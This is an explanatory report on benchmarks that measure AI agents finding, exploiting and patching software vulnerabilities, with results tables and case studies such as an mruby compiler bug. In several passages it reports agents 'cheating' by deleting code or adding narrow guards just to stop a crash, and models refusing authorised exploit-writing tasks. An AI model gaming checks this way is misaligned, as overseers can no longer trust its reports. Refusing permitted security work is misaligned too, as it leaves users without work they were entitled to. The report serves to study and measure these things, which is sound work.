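After finding a bug, older models were more likely to fail at a later stage. On the first 615 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, triggered a crash in 18.1% and completed a repair in 10.6%, so it failed to fix about four in ten of the bugs it had found.

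The project's tests rejected almost no patches, lowering GPT-5.4's success rate by only 0.3 points. This is weak evidence that the patches were harmless, because the agents could run the tests in advance and edit until their patches passed, and because such tests miss many changes in behaviour, as Team Atlanta's review showed.

Only a third of GPT-5.4's successful end-to-end runs produced a patch that also stopped the original PoC. Shi and colleagues infer that the agent fixed a different vulnerability in the other runs, and they count these as genuine successes because a large program often contains several. But some of those runs may have repaired the intended vulnerability only partly, and the final check can't distinguish the two cases. For example, a patch to the packet program might reject only the length the agent tried.

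The gap between finding and patching is therefore much wider for a particular bug than for bugs in general. GPT-5.4 patched 87% of the intended bugs when it had the PoC, but found and patched only 22% without it. The 22% is arguably the more relevant number for a defender, who cares about all of a program's bugs, though an attacker might be satisfied with the 68%.

Part of the gap comes from the $10 limit, because Claude Opus 4.6 costs much more per token than the other two models. Without the limit, the share of tasks in which it triggered a crash rose from 39.7% to 66.3%, but its patch-only score only rose from 84.1% to 85.8%. The difference between the two scores fell from 44 points to fewer than 20. An agent with the PoC seems to need little budget to do as well as it can, while a search can use up almost any budget.

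All these bugs are old and their fixes are public, so Shi and colleagues tested for memorization by comparing end-to-end success on bugs disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 19.4% of the earlier tasks and 18.8% of the later ones. GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). These results are only weak evidence that memorization didn't raise the patch-only scores, where it would help most, because a model in the end-to-end setting must at least find the right part of the code before it can use a fix it remembers.

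### Five other designs

CyberGym-E2E covers only memory errors in C and C++, and it gives its patch-only agents about as much help as one could reasonably expect. Other benchmarks differ in one or both respects.

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities, many in web applications, for which organisations had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, covers smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often hold money. It contains 117 vulnerabilities from 40 security audits according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), though early reports put the number at 120. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) uses OSS-Fuzz bugs, as CyberGym does, but ones discovered after the period CyberGym covers. CWE-bench uses new vulnerabilities planted in real projects.

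| Test | What the agent has before it patches | What its patch must pass |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym-E2E, patch-only | PoC and crash log | Build; PoC; project's tests |
| CyberGym-E2E, end-to-end | Only what it has found itself | Build; its own PoC; project's tests |
| BountyBench | Details of the vulnerability | One prepared exploit; project's tests; checks on the server and database |
| EVMbench | The code, plus a hint in some runs | Exploit tests; original tests |
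| CyberBench | PoC and crash report | Build; PoC; comparison with the maintainers' fixed version on hidden inputs |
| CWE-bench | The code and a description of the threats | Prepared exploits; functionality tests |

The fifth design, ZeroDayBench (2026), varies how much the agent is told about the bug. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, it has 22 tasks with vulnerabilities planted in real projects, and five levels of information the agent can receive. In principle this is the best way to separate finding from fixing, because the bug stays the same and only the agent's knowledge changes. But with 22 tasks, each one accounts for 4.5 percentage points of the score, so only large differences between levels would mean much.

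### Noticing a bug and triggering it

CyberGym-E2E's first stage tests noticing a flaw and constructing a file that reaches it as a single task. An agent that sees a missing length check but can't construct a file that gets past six other checks to the faulty line would fail the stage, just like an agent that noticed nothing.

In the original CyberGym, the agent is given a description of the bug and has to demonstrate it. Wang and colleagues reported that the best agents succeeded only about 20% of the time. GPT-5 scored 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without. These scores are from 2025 models and are now out of date, but they show that an agent could know roughly what was wrong and usually still fail to demonstrate it. In some of CyberGym-E2E's "discovery" failures, the agent probably also had a rough idea of the bug but could not demonstrate it.

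EVMbench's Detect mode avoids the problem by requiring only a written report. A language model then judges whether the report includes each vulnerability that human auditors had found. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested three such judges in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* and found them reliable. All three accepted all 120 valid reports, and the worst accepted 3 of 120 incorrect ones.

Peng and colleagues also collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts that happened after the tested models were released. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the judge could grade (65%). But when five agents each had six hours per case to carry out a profitable attack, all 110 attempts failed. Some agents got stuck on how the contract interacted with other contracts, and some gave up after repeated failed transactions.

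Peng and colleagues say this contradicts EVMbench's conclusion that discovery is the main bottleneck. It does for attacks on real contracts, but they did not test patching. A description of the flaw may be enough for a defender, because a developer can add a missing check without being able to steal anything.

Grading written reports makes detection look easier than it is, because neither EVMbench nor Peng and colleagues subtract points for false alarms. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) also reviewed EVMbench's list of vulnerabilities and found at least four "high severity" entries that nobody could exploit in practice, so an agent that correctly ignores them loses points in Detect.

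### When the agent is told what is wrong

BountyBench produced the most lopsided results in favour of patching. Its Detect task gives the agent the code, access to a running copy of the system and sometimes user accounts. The agent must write an exploit that either works on the current version but fails once one of the listed vulnerabilities is repaired, or visibly damages the server or its data. The Exploit and Patch tasks give the agent details of a specific vulnerability. Each agent had up to three attempts.

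One of the bugs was in Lunary, a platform for developers of AI applications. Any user could delete another organisation's project, because the program never checked who owned it. The fix adds one condition to the database command, requiring the project to belong to the user's organisation. Most web developers could write this in a minute after reading the report. To find the bug, somebody has to think of logging in with one account and trying to delete another account's project.

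Eight agents took part. These four show the same two models in different frameworks, with success rates in percent.

| Model | Framework | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Codex CLI | 12.5 | 47.5 | 90.0 |
| o3 | Custom agent | 0.0 | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Code | 5.0 | 57.5 | 87.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom agent | 5.0 | 67.5 | 60.0 |

All eight agents were better at patching than at detecting, and even the worst patcher, at 35%, scored well above the best detector. But the agents had much less information when detecting. When they were told the type of weakness (the CWE), the total reward value of the bugs they detected rose from $9,700 to $18,705. The Detect score is also probably too low, since an agent that finds a genuine vulnerability missing from the list usually gets no credit.

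Exploit and Patch are easier to compare, because the agent knows about the vulnerability in both, but which is harder depends on the framework. Patching was much easier than exploiting in Codex CLI and Claude Code. It was slightly harder for both models in the custom agent, which could only run shell commands and was limited to 50 model calls. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial frameworks' tools for reading and editing files help more with patches than with attacks. o3's patch score dropped from 90% to 35% when the framework changed, so neither score measures the model's ability alone.

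Shi and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 patched 77.4% of bugs when run in Claude Code and 68.9% when run in OpenHands, an open-source framework. Its rate of triggering crashes fell by about half, from 18.1% in Claude Code to 9.3% in OpenHands. OpenHands tended to read whole files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, so OpenHands filled its context window sooner. This matters more when the agent has to search half a million lines than when it can find the line in a crash log.

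### When nobody says where the bug is

Patching loses most of its advantage in EVMbench, where the agent normally has to find the vulnerabilities before it can patch them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex patched 41.5% and exploited 72%, and that the best detector, Claude Opus 4.6, found 45.6%.

In another EVMbench experiment, GPT-5.2 patched 90.2% when given a hint about which mechanism was broken, according to Peng and colleagues. GPT-5.2 is the older of the two models, so the higher score almost certainly comes from the hint. The EVMbench researchers concluded that patching was hard mostly because the vulnerability was hard to find in a large codebase. OpenAI's announcement instead says that agents struggle to remove subtle vulnerabilities while keeping full functionality. That may be true in some cases,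 but the 90% score with a hint suggests it was a minor problem on these tasks, at least by the standard of the tests.

When Peng and colleagues ran GPT-5.3-Codex in Detect mode using Codex CLI, it found between 22% and 28% of the vulnerabilities, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. Yet the same model patched 41.5% in Patch mode without being told where the vulnerabilities were. One reason is that the scores cover different vulnerabilities. TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts* notes that the Patch and Exploit modes use smaller sets than Detect, and that OpenAI made sure the vulnerabilities in Patch were exploitable. Those may be easier to notice. OpenAI also says that agents in Detect mode sometimes stopped after finding one problem. The higher patching score is therefore weak evidence about which task is harder.

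Agents have become much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities without directions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 67.1% of CWE-bench's tasks on an average attempt, and 79.2% at least once in four attempts. GPT-6 Astra passed 64.2% on an average attempt. Since an agent can hardly fix a vulnerability it hasn't found, these scores set a rough minimum for detection. Agents in early 2026 often scored lower than this on EVMbench when they only had to report what they had found, although the two benchmarks are too different to compare directly. CWE-bench doesn't score detection separately, so its results don't show whether agents failed the remaining third of attempts at the search or at the repair.

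### When the check is stricter

CyberGym-E2E's patch scores are less certain than its crash scores because they count plausible patches, some of which may be wrong. GPT-5.4 produced plausible patches for 87.1% of bugs when given the PoC and triggered a crash in 67.9% of tasks. If fewer than 78% of its plausible patches were correct (67.9 divided by 87.1), it would correctly repair fewer bugs than it can trigger. The threshold is 77% for Claude Opus 4.6 without a cost limit and 57% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

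These thresholds seem realistic. In Team Atlanta's manual review of patches by models of about the same age, between 60% and 80% of the plausible patches were correct. At those rates, GPT-5.4's patch-only score would fall to between 52% and 70%. The bugs were different, and the true rate for CyberGym-E2E may be higher. But from this evidence, it isn't clear that the best agents were better at repairing a bug when given the PoC than at triggering some bug from scratch. Patching alone would still score far higher than finding and fixing the intended bug, which GPT-5.4 did 22% of the time even under the lenient check.

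CyberBench is closer to a direct test, with current models and a stricter check on patches. In its PoC track of 60 tasks, the agent gets the source code and the program to attack, but no description of the bug. In its patch track of 56 tasks, the agent gets the PoC and the crash report. The harness compares the patched program with the maintainers' fixed version on inputs the agent has never seen. All models use the same simple framework, mini-swe-agent.

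The hidden inputs do not catch every superficial repair. Vals AI describes a case from the smart-card library OpenSC in which three agents passed with short patches to a single file, while the maintainers had made a broader change to two other files. In another case it describes, from the XML library libxml2, a patch that treated the symptom failed, while a GPT-5.5 patch that corrected the program's memory management passed.

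As of November 5, 2026, a model called Wonder led with an overall score of 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. These scores are consistent with a plain average of the two tracks. If Vals AI calculates them that way, only a few combinations of whole tasks can produce each score. Wonder's would come from either 45 PoCs and 48 patches or all 60 PoCs and 34 patches. The first seems more likely, because a perfect score at finding bugs would be surprising, and it would give Wonder 75% for PoCs and 86% for patches. The corresponding figures are 67% and 89% for GPT-6 Sol, and 70% and 86% for Gemini 4 Argon. If this inference is right, the agents still scored 11 to 23 points higher on patches than on PoCs under a stricter check, but they again had the PoC when they wrote the patch.

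Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, so scores lower in the ranking partly reflect what companies allow their models to do. GPT-6 Astra is 45th of 48 with 41.07%, and its runs averaged about four minutes, compared with 12 for GPT-6 Sol. A model with 46 correct patches and no PoCs would get exactly the same score. That would fit a model that refused to write attacks but was otherwise good at patching. On CWE-bench, where the agent only has to submit a repair, Astra was within three points of the leader.

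When a model refuses to write exploits but agrees to fix code, its refusals exaggerate the gap between finding and patching. Refusals may also have affected BountyBench, where o3 refused 14.1% of the time in Codex CLI but only 0.37% of the time in the custom agent, which described the work as authorised security research.

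## PatchBench and bugs whose cause lies away from the crash

When *SEC-bench* appeared in 2025, the best agent patched 34.0% of its 200 vulnerabilities. The benchmark has since grown to 300, and Shen and colleagues found that Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol patched 97.3% of them, with a budget of at most $5 per vulnerability.

Shen and colleagues doubted this score because the agent might have memorized the public fixes and because SEC-bench still tested each patch on only one PoC. They built PatchBench, released in September 2026, to reduce both problems. The same agent solved 59.2% of PatchBench's tasks.

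### A compiler bug that crashes somewhere else

CVE-2022-1276 is a vulnerability in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. mruby's compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then carries out. When the program calls a function with 14 or fewer arguments (the values given to the function), the compiler passes them individually. With 15 or more, it packs them into an array, a list stored as a single value, and the virtual machine unpacks it.

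The compiler could leave arguments unpacked when the virtual machine would read them as packed. In one kind of assignment, a keyword argument and the value to be assigned take up two extra places, so the compiler has to start packing at 13 ordinary arguments. One line correctly set the limit to 13, but a later check used 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler passed 15 separate values. The virtual machine treated a count of 15 as a sign of packed arguments, so it used the first value as the address of an array.

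The sanitizer stops the program in the virtual machine, after the compiler has finished, so the crash stack, which lists the functions running at that moment, does not point to the compiler's mistake. OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), an entry in an open vulnerability database, also describes the symptom, an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`, the virtual machine's function for reading arguments. But the linked fix changes `gen_assignment`, a function in the compiler.

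mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent added a check to the virtual machine, so that it unpacks the first value only if that value really is an array. This stops the PoC, but the check covers only assignments to part of a string, and a similar assignment to part of an array still reads out of bounds. Worse, if the first argument happens to be a genuine array, the check passes and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole argument list. The program then carries on with the wrong values and gives no warning.

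On SEC-bench, 81% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack. That is usually reasonable, because the developers' fix was outside the stack in only 92 of the 300 tasks. But in those 92 tasks, 64% of the agent's patches still changed a function on the stack and passed. These figures imply a rate of about 88% for the other 208 tasks, so the agent patched outside the stack more often when the cause was elsewhere, but not often enough. Some of the patches on the stack may be good repairs in a different place from the developers', and a single PoC can't distinguish those from patches like the one for mruby.

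### Did the models remember the fixes?

To look for memorization, Shen and colleagues measured how closely each patch resembled the developers' fix. Ordinary text comparison works badly here, because a reworded comment makes two identical repairs look different. They therefore devised a score from 0 to 1 called DiffBLEU, adapted from an existing measure of similarity between programs:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × BLEU(Δr, Δc) + 0.3 × BLEUw(Δr, Δc) + 0.2 × Match_ast(Cr, Cc) + 0.2 × Match_df(Cr, Cc)

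Δr is the developers' patch and Δc the agent's. Cr and Cc are the relevant pieces of code around each patch. The four terms measure different things:

- BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is the share of short word sequences in the agent's patch that also occur in the developers' patch.
- BLEUw is the same, but gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, such as "if" and "while".
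- Match_ast is the share of matching pieces when both programs are drawn as trees of nested statements.
- Match_df is the share of matching links between variables, where a link records that one value depends on another.

Before comparing patches, the software removes comments, replaces numbers and strings with placeholders, and keeps tokens in added lines from matching tokens in deleted lines. If a patch scores 0.70, 0.75, 0.90 and 0.85 on the four terms, its DiffBLEU is 0.21 + 0.225 + 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.785. Shen and colleagues count anything above 0.75 as memorized.

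They chose the threshold on 100 bugs, using patches that three security researchers had labelled as similar or not similar to the developers' fix, and then tested it on another 100 bugs. In the second set, every patch above the threshold had been called similar by most of the researchers, compared with only 1.1% of the patches below it.

They then ran three models on SEC-bench, both alone and as agents. A model working alone received the code that the developers had changed and wrote one patch without testing it. A model working as an agent had the whole project and the PoC, and could compile and run the program. The table gives the percentage of patches that scored above 0.75.

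| Model | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3 | 22.0 (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7 | 27.7 (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0 | 24.3 (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11 | 25 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent sees more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix. That may be right, but the evidence is weak because the security researchers judged whether two patches were alike, not whether the model had seen the original. For the packet program, almost any competent programmer would refuse lengths above 64 just before the copy, and if two people did so independently, their patches would probably score above 0.75. The developers' fixes in *SEC-bench* average 17.3 lines, but the longest has 650, so a typical fix is probably shorter than the average.

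DiffBLEU also discards the wording of error messages, which is some of the best evidence of copying. Two programmers may well write the same comparison independently, but they will rarely word an error message the same way. In an example from OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same guard as the developers in the same place, but with a different error message. It also changed the limit of a loop that the developers had not changed. The patch looks at least as much like an independent repair as a recalled one.

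The increase from 11% to 25% also has an innocent explanation. Agents could test their patches and try again, so they presumably produced more working patches, and working patches for the same small bug tend to look alike.

A better test would compare similarity scores for bugs fixed before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. *SEC-bench* included a small test like this in 2025, but it compared success rates, on 15 bugs from each side of the cutoff. GPT-4o patched 5 of the earlier bugs and 6 of the later ones, and Claude 3 Haiku patched 3 and 2. These numbers are too small to rule out memorization, and the models are old. Shen and colleagues say they can't identify what a model memorized, because the companies don't publish their training data.

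### How PatchBench builds a task

PatchBench takes its bugs from ARVO, a public collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs in C and C++, each with a PoC and the developers' fix. Shen and colleagues kept only bugs where the fix lay outside the functions on the crash stack. They also wanted it to be some distance away, so they ran the PoC and recorded two stacks: one when the program first reached the code that the fix changes, and one when it crashed. If Fp and Fc are the sets of functions on these stacks, their overlap is the Jaccard similarity:

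ρ = |Fp ∩ Fc| / |Fp ∪ Fc|

The overlap between the two stacks is the number of functions on both divided by the number on at least one. A bug's overlap had to be at most 1/2.

Suppose a program crashes in `copy_name` with the stack `main`, `parse`, `read_header`, `copy_name`. If the fix belongs in `check_length`, which `read_header` called just before `copy_name`, the stack for the fix is `main`, `parse`, `read_header`, `check_length`. Three of the five distinct functions appear in both stacks, so ρ is 0.6 and the bug is excluded, even though `check_length` isn't on the crash stack. If the stack for the faulty code is instead `main`, `load`, `build_table`, only `main` appears in both, out of six distinct functions, so ρ is about 0.17 and the bug is kept.

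The next two steps make it harder to reuse an old fix. Shen and colleagues reversed the developers' fix into a change that restores the bug, then used binary search to find the newest version of the project where that change still works. For it to work, the program has to compile, the PoC has to trigger the same sanitizer error, and the old fix has to stop that error. They then altered the code around the bug without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, rewriting loops, or moving a condition into a new function. They repaired by hand any alteration that broke the program.

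After this, an agent can't paste in the old fix unchanged, because the lines it would replace are different. A model could still have memorized the main idea of the fix, such as that mruby's compiler used 14 where it needed 13. That would be enough to solve the task, and DiffBLEU might not detect it. Shen and colleagues also switched off web access so the agents could not look up a fix during the test.

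Finally, Shen and colleagues checked every fix by hand, because some of the fixes in ARVO don't remove the bug. One supposed fix in the graphics library Skia changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted, so the PoC stopped working but the overflow remained. They discarded such tasks. More often, the developers had mixed the fix with unrelated changes, which the researchers removed. This left a reference patch for each task. The finished benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 projects, covering 16 CWEs.

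### Testing a patch on more than one input

Meta had tried stricter checks in April 2025 with AutoPatchBench, which has 136 bugs from the same collection. Its checks cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the 113 simpler bugs from 61.1% (69 bugs) to 5.3% (6 bugs).

The patching software was partly to blame. It showed the model only the functions on the crash stack and told it to assume that the cause was in one of them. The model could hardly have produced a correct patch for a bug like mruby's. Meta also found that models "cheated" more often, by changing or removing code just to prevent the crash, when the software asked them to retry within the same conversation.

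PatchBench compares the two programs' outputs, whereas AutoPatchBench compares values inside them. PatchBench gets its inputs from two fuzzers, each run for ten minutes on the vulnerable program. One starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the code, and branches off at various points. It found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug. The other is an ordinary fuzzer that explores more widely, and it found a median of 4.

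The harness runs these inputs on the vulnerable program and on the version with the reference patch. Those that crash only the vulnerable version become the crashing inputs, and those that crash neither become the benign inputs. An agent solves a task if its patch passes all of these checks:

| Check | What the patched program must do |
|---|---|
| Security | Trigger no sanitizer error on any crashing input, including the original PoC |
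| New errors | Trigger no sanitizer error on any benign input |
| Output | Produce the same output as the reference version on every benign input whose output can be compared |
| Unit tests | Pass every project test that the reference version passes |

The output can be decoded values, parsed objects or file contents, depending on the program. Shen and colleagues ran the reference version three times and discarded any input whose output varied.

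For the packet program, the security check would catch a patch that enlarges the buffer to 256 bytes if the fuzzers tried a long enough packet. The output check would catch a patch that sets the limit to 32 bytes if they tried a message of 33 to 64 bytes. A patch that shortens long messages and one that refuses them can both pass, because the harness compares output only on inputs that were harmless before the patch.

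However, a task needs only one benign input whose output can be compared and one unit test that the reference version passes, so some tasks may have much weaker checks than others.

### What the agents scored

Shen and colleagues tested eight general coding agents and the patching software of the three leading teams in the AI Cyber Challenge: Atlantis from Team Atlanta, Buttercup from Trail of Bits, and RoboDuck from Theori. Every agent received the PoC and the sanitizer report. The figures are percentages of the 213 tasks.

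| Agent | Stopped the PoC | Passed security | Passed all behaviour checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 62.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
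| Buttercup | 72.3 | 58.2 | 64.8 | 42.7 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7 | 48.8 | 60.6 | 31.5 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 |
| Average | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

On average, the agents stopped the PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%, so checking the PoC alone inflated their scores by a factor of 1.83. Codex stopped 207 PoCs, but 33 of those patches failed on other crashing inputs and another 48 failed only the behaviour checks, which left 126 correct patches. The three best agents are within five tasks of each other, so their order means little.

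The behaviour scores are hard to interpret on their own. RoboDuck and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the behaviour checks more often than they stopped the PoC, probably because a program that an agent has barely changed still does most of what it should.

Codex's PoC score was almost the same on SEC-bench (97.3%) and PatchBench (97.2%), even though PatchBench has harder bugs and altered code. On SEC-bench, 22.0% of its patches exceeded the DiffBLEU threshold, but none did on PatchBench, so the agent evidently didn't need to copy fixes to stop a PoC. If memorization helped on SEC-bench, it probably improved the quality of the patches, which SEC-bench barely measures.

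The fall in similarity doesn't prove that the SEC-bench patches came from memory either. About 40% of the PatchBench patches scored zero because they changed none of the places the reference patch changed. Bugs chosen because their cause lies away from the crash would produce low scores even if no model had memorized anything.

### A different ranking

GPT-5 in OpenHands had the fourth-highest PoC score but came eighth in tasks solved. Its PoC score was 18 points higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash's in the same framework, but it solved four fewer tasks. That four-task gap is small, but the disappearance of an 18-point lead is unlikely to be chance. As in Team Atlanta's manual review, the automatic checks that most benchmarks use made a mediocre agent look good.

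RoboDuck came last, but 64% of its patches that stopped the PoC also solved the task, compared with 44% for GPT-5. This was the highest share of any agent. RoboDuck's framework lets the model end a run when it isn't confident, which may explain both its low rank and its high share. Meta had similarly suggested in 2025 that a model should be able to report that it can't fix a bug, even if this lowered its success rate somewhat.

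The competition systems did worse than general agents with the same model. Buttercup and RoboDuck used GPT-5.6 Sol, as did the two agents at the top of the table. Atlantis used it with Claude Opus 4.8 and had a budget of $20 per task, while the others had $5. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to designs that made sense for weaker models. One of Atlantis's patching agents can change only a single function, and another rewrites its whole patch from a fixed template at every attempt. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's search tool failed to find the relevant code and the system produced no patch. RoboDuck stops if it can't apply a patch.

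This supports the earlier explanation of why studies disagree about frameworks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, switching between Codex and OpenHands changed the result by two tasks, while the more restrictive systems solved many fewer. But general frameworks don't always perform alike. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56.8% of tasks in Claude Code and 47.9% in OpenHands, a difference of 19.

Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit for three agents from $5 to $25 per task, which hardly helped. Codex improved from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. The $25 limit cut off at most 1.4% of any agent's runs, so the agents usually stopped on their own before reaching it. This is understandable, because the only commands they received for testing a patch were to compile the program and run the original PoC. Once that PoC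 no longer crashes the program, the agent has no further sign that its patch is wrong. All the models ran at medium reasoning effort, and raising that setting might have helped more than raising the spending limit.

Together, the 11 agents solved 146 tasks and left 67 unsolved. The best single agent solved 126, so even a perfect method of choosing among the agents' patches would add only about nine percentage points. The study doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which lead on CWE-bench.

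### How the patches went wrong

Shen and colleagues examined patches that stopped the PoC but failed another check. In about half of them, the agent had added a local guard near the crash that didn't cover every route to the bug. This accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failed patches, 47 of Claude Code's 87, and 39 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 72. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged a list just before the point where the program wrote past its end. That protected one list, but the same bad values could still overflow others further on.

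Other patches stopped every crash but left the program behaving incorrectly. Assimp, a library for 3D models, had a loop that sometimes skipped a face of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model. Users would get a damaged model, and no sanitizer would detect the error.

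Some agents removed the code that crashed. This can be correct, such as when a program releases the same memory twice and the agent deletes the second release. But in nDPI, a tool for analysing network traffic, Buttercup removed an overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted information from encrypted connections, so nDPI lost that feature.

The least common fault was a guard so broad that it refused valid inputs, like a limit of 32 in the packet program. Agents more often made their guards too narrow. Team Atlanta's reviewers found the opposite in their own set, where more patches changed normal behaviour than treated the symptom. The difference is probably because PatchBench selects bugs where the crash is a poor guide to the cause.

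The output check rejected many patches that passed every other check. Without it, the average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher, with increases ranging from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for GPT-5. To see whether the check was rejecting good patches, Shen and colleagues read all 18 of Codex's patches that failed only on output. All 18 were bad. In 15 of them, the agent had misidentified where the fault was, and in the other 3 it had written a guard that was too broad.

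The projects' own tests also rejected more patches in PatchBench than in CyberGym-E2E, where they rejected almost none. On average, the agents' patches failed these tests in 20% of PatchBench tasks, perhaps because the agents had no ready-made command for running the tests beforehand.

### How much the 59% means

PatchBench deliberately excludes most bugs, because in most the crash stack leads directly to the fault. In SEC-bench, the developers' fix was outside the stack in only 31% of tasks, and PatchBench's limit on overlap would exclude some of those. An agent that solves 59% of PatchBench would probably do much better on an ordinary sample of crashes, even with the same strict checks. Nobody has published that comparison, so it isn't clear how far the 97.3% result on SEC-bench would fall if only the checks changed.

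The score is also slightly too high by PatchBench's own standard. When Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand, they found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the root cause in place. Rejecting those patches, about 9 of 126 for Codex, would lower its score to roughly 55%. The patches failed in situations that the test inputs never reached. Even so, PatchBench's oracle is much more reliable than AutoPatchBench's was in Meta's small sample, where experts rejected 7 of the 12 patches that had passed every check. Better agents may account for part of that improvement.

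PatchBench also needs a reference patch. That is fine for a benchmark, but a maintainer with a new vulnerability has no correct version to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, but warn that this comparison can't account for behaviour that a correct patch changes on purpose.

### Checking a patch without a correct version

*DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) developed this idea into a working method in October. Its rule is that a patch should change the program's behavior on the PoC but not on inputs that the vulnerable program handled without crashing. Any input on which a patch breaks this rule is a "witness" that a developer can run and inspect.

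One example is a bug in OpenSC, the smart-card library. The program converts a name into a number and uses the number as a position in a list, without checking that the list is long enough. The developers added the missing check. A bad patch instead reversed the test for whether the conversion had worked, so the program rejected every valid name. This patch stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests, but a single valid name shows the fault, because the vulnerable program creates a file for that name and the patched one doesn't.

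To find such inputs, Sarker and Lahiri had Claude Opus 4.6 read both versions and describe cases where they should behave differently. Another agent turned each description into an input. The software then ran both versions on each input and compared the values each wrote to variables in the affected function.

They tested the method on 385 patches for 118 vulnerabilities from CyberGym-E2E. Of the patches, 134 were the developers' fixes or equivalent to them, and 251 were wrong but stopped the PoC. Recall is the share of wrong patches that a method flagged, and a false alarm is a correct patch that it flagged.

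| Method | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Run the patched program and look only for crashes or build failures | 6% | Not stated |
| Compare both programs on random variations of the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Compare both programs on inputs suggested by the model | 64% | 18% |
| Let the model read the code, without running anything | 79% | 19% |

Comparing behaviour clearly helps, but only with well-chosen inputs. Surprisingly, the model did better when nobody ran its suggestions. Some of its descriptions were probably right even though the inputs made from them failed to show the difference. Requiring at least 12 suggested witnesses per patch eliminated the false alarms but reduced recall to 16%.

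The value of a warning depends on how many patches are wrong to begin with. Suppose 20 out of 100 plausible patches are wrong, as with the best agents in Team Atlanta's review. At 64% recall and 18% false alarms, the method would flag about 13 of the wrong patches and 14 of the correct ones. A developer who reviewed only those 27 patches would miss the other 7 wrong ones. That is less work than reviewing all 100, but the method misses too many wrong patches to be used for accepting patches automatically.

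Many false alarms are unavoidable under this rule because developers' fixes often change behavior other than the crash. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to shortcomings in their comparison software. In the mruby bug, for example, the vulnerable program didn't crash when the first argument was a genuine array, but it used the wrong values. On that input, the rule would flag the developers' fix for correcting the values and pass the agent's patch, which still uses the wrong ones.

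The trial included few bugs of this sort. Sarker and Lahiri made the wrong patches by altering correct ones, for example by reversing a comparison or shifting a limit by one, so most of the wrong patches still change the right part of the program. They also chose only vulnerabilities where the flaw and the fix are in the same function, whereas PatchBench selects bugs whose fix is far from the crash. The 64% recall may therefore be too high an estimate for patches like the agent's repair of mruby.

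## The Northwestern study of maintainers' tests and of the benchmark's own effects

A developer's test is one that the maintainers added with their own fix. Evaluators can reuse it without fuzzing or vetting a reference patch. In October 2026, Le and colleagues at Northwestern University used such tests to judge patches for 112 old bugs. They also varied the evaluation, for example by adding instructions to the prompt, to measure how much the same model's score changed.

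### Old bugs with the maintainers' own tests

The 112 bugs come from 84 open-source projects, with 25 bugs in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. Go and Rust prevent many of the memory errors that are common in C, so more of their bugs are logic errors. Several of the Go projects, for example, are libraries that check login tokens. Two of the entries duplicate the buggy and fixed versions of other entries, which leaves 110 distinct repairs.

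By default, the agent gets a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but no PoC. For C and C++, the description usually includes the sanitizer's crash report. The agent has 30 minutes, no internet access and no project history. The harness then runs its four checks in order: build, PoC, regression tests and developer's test.

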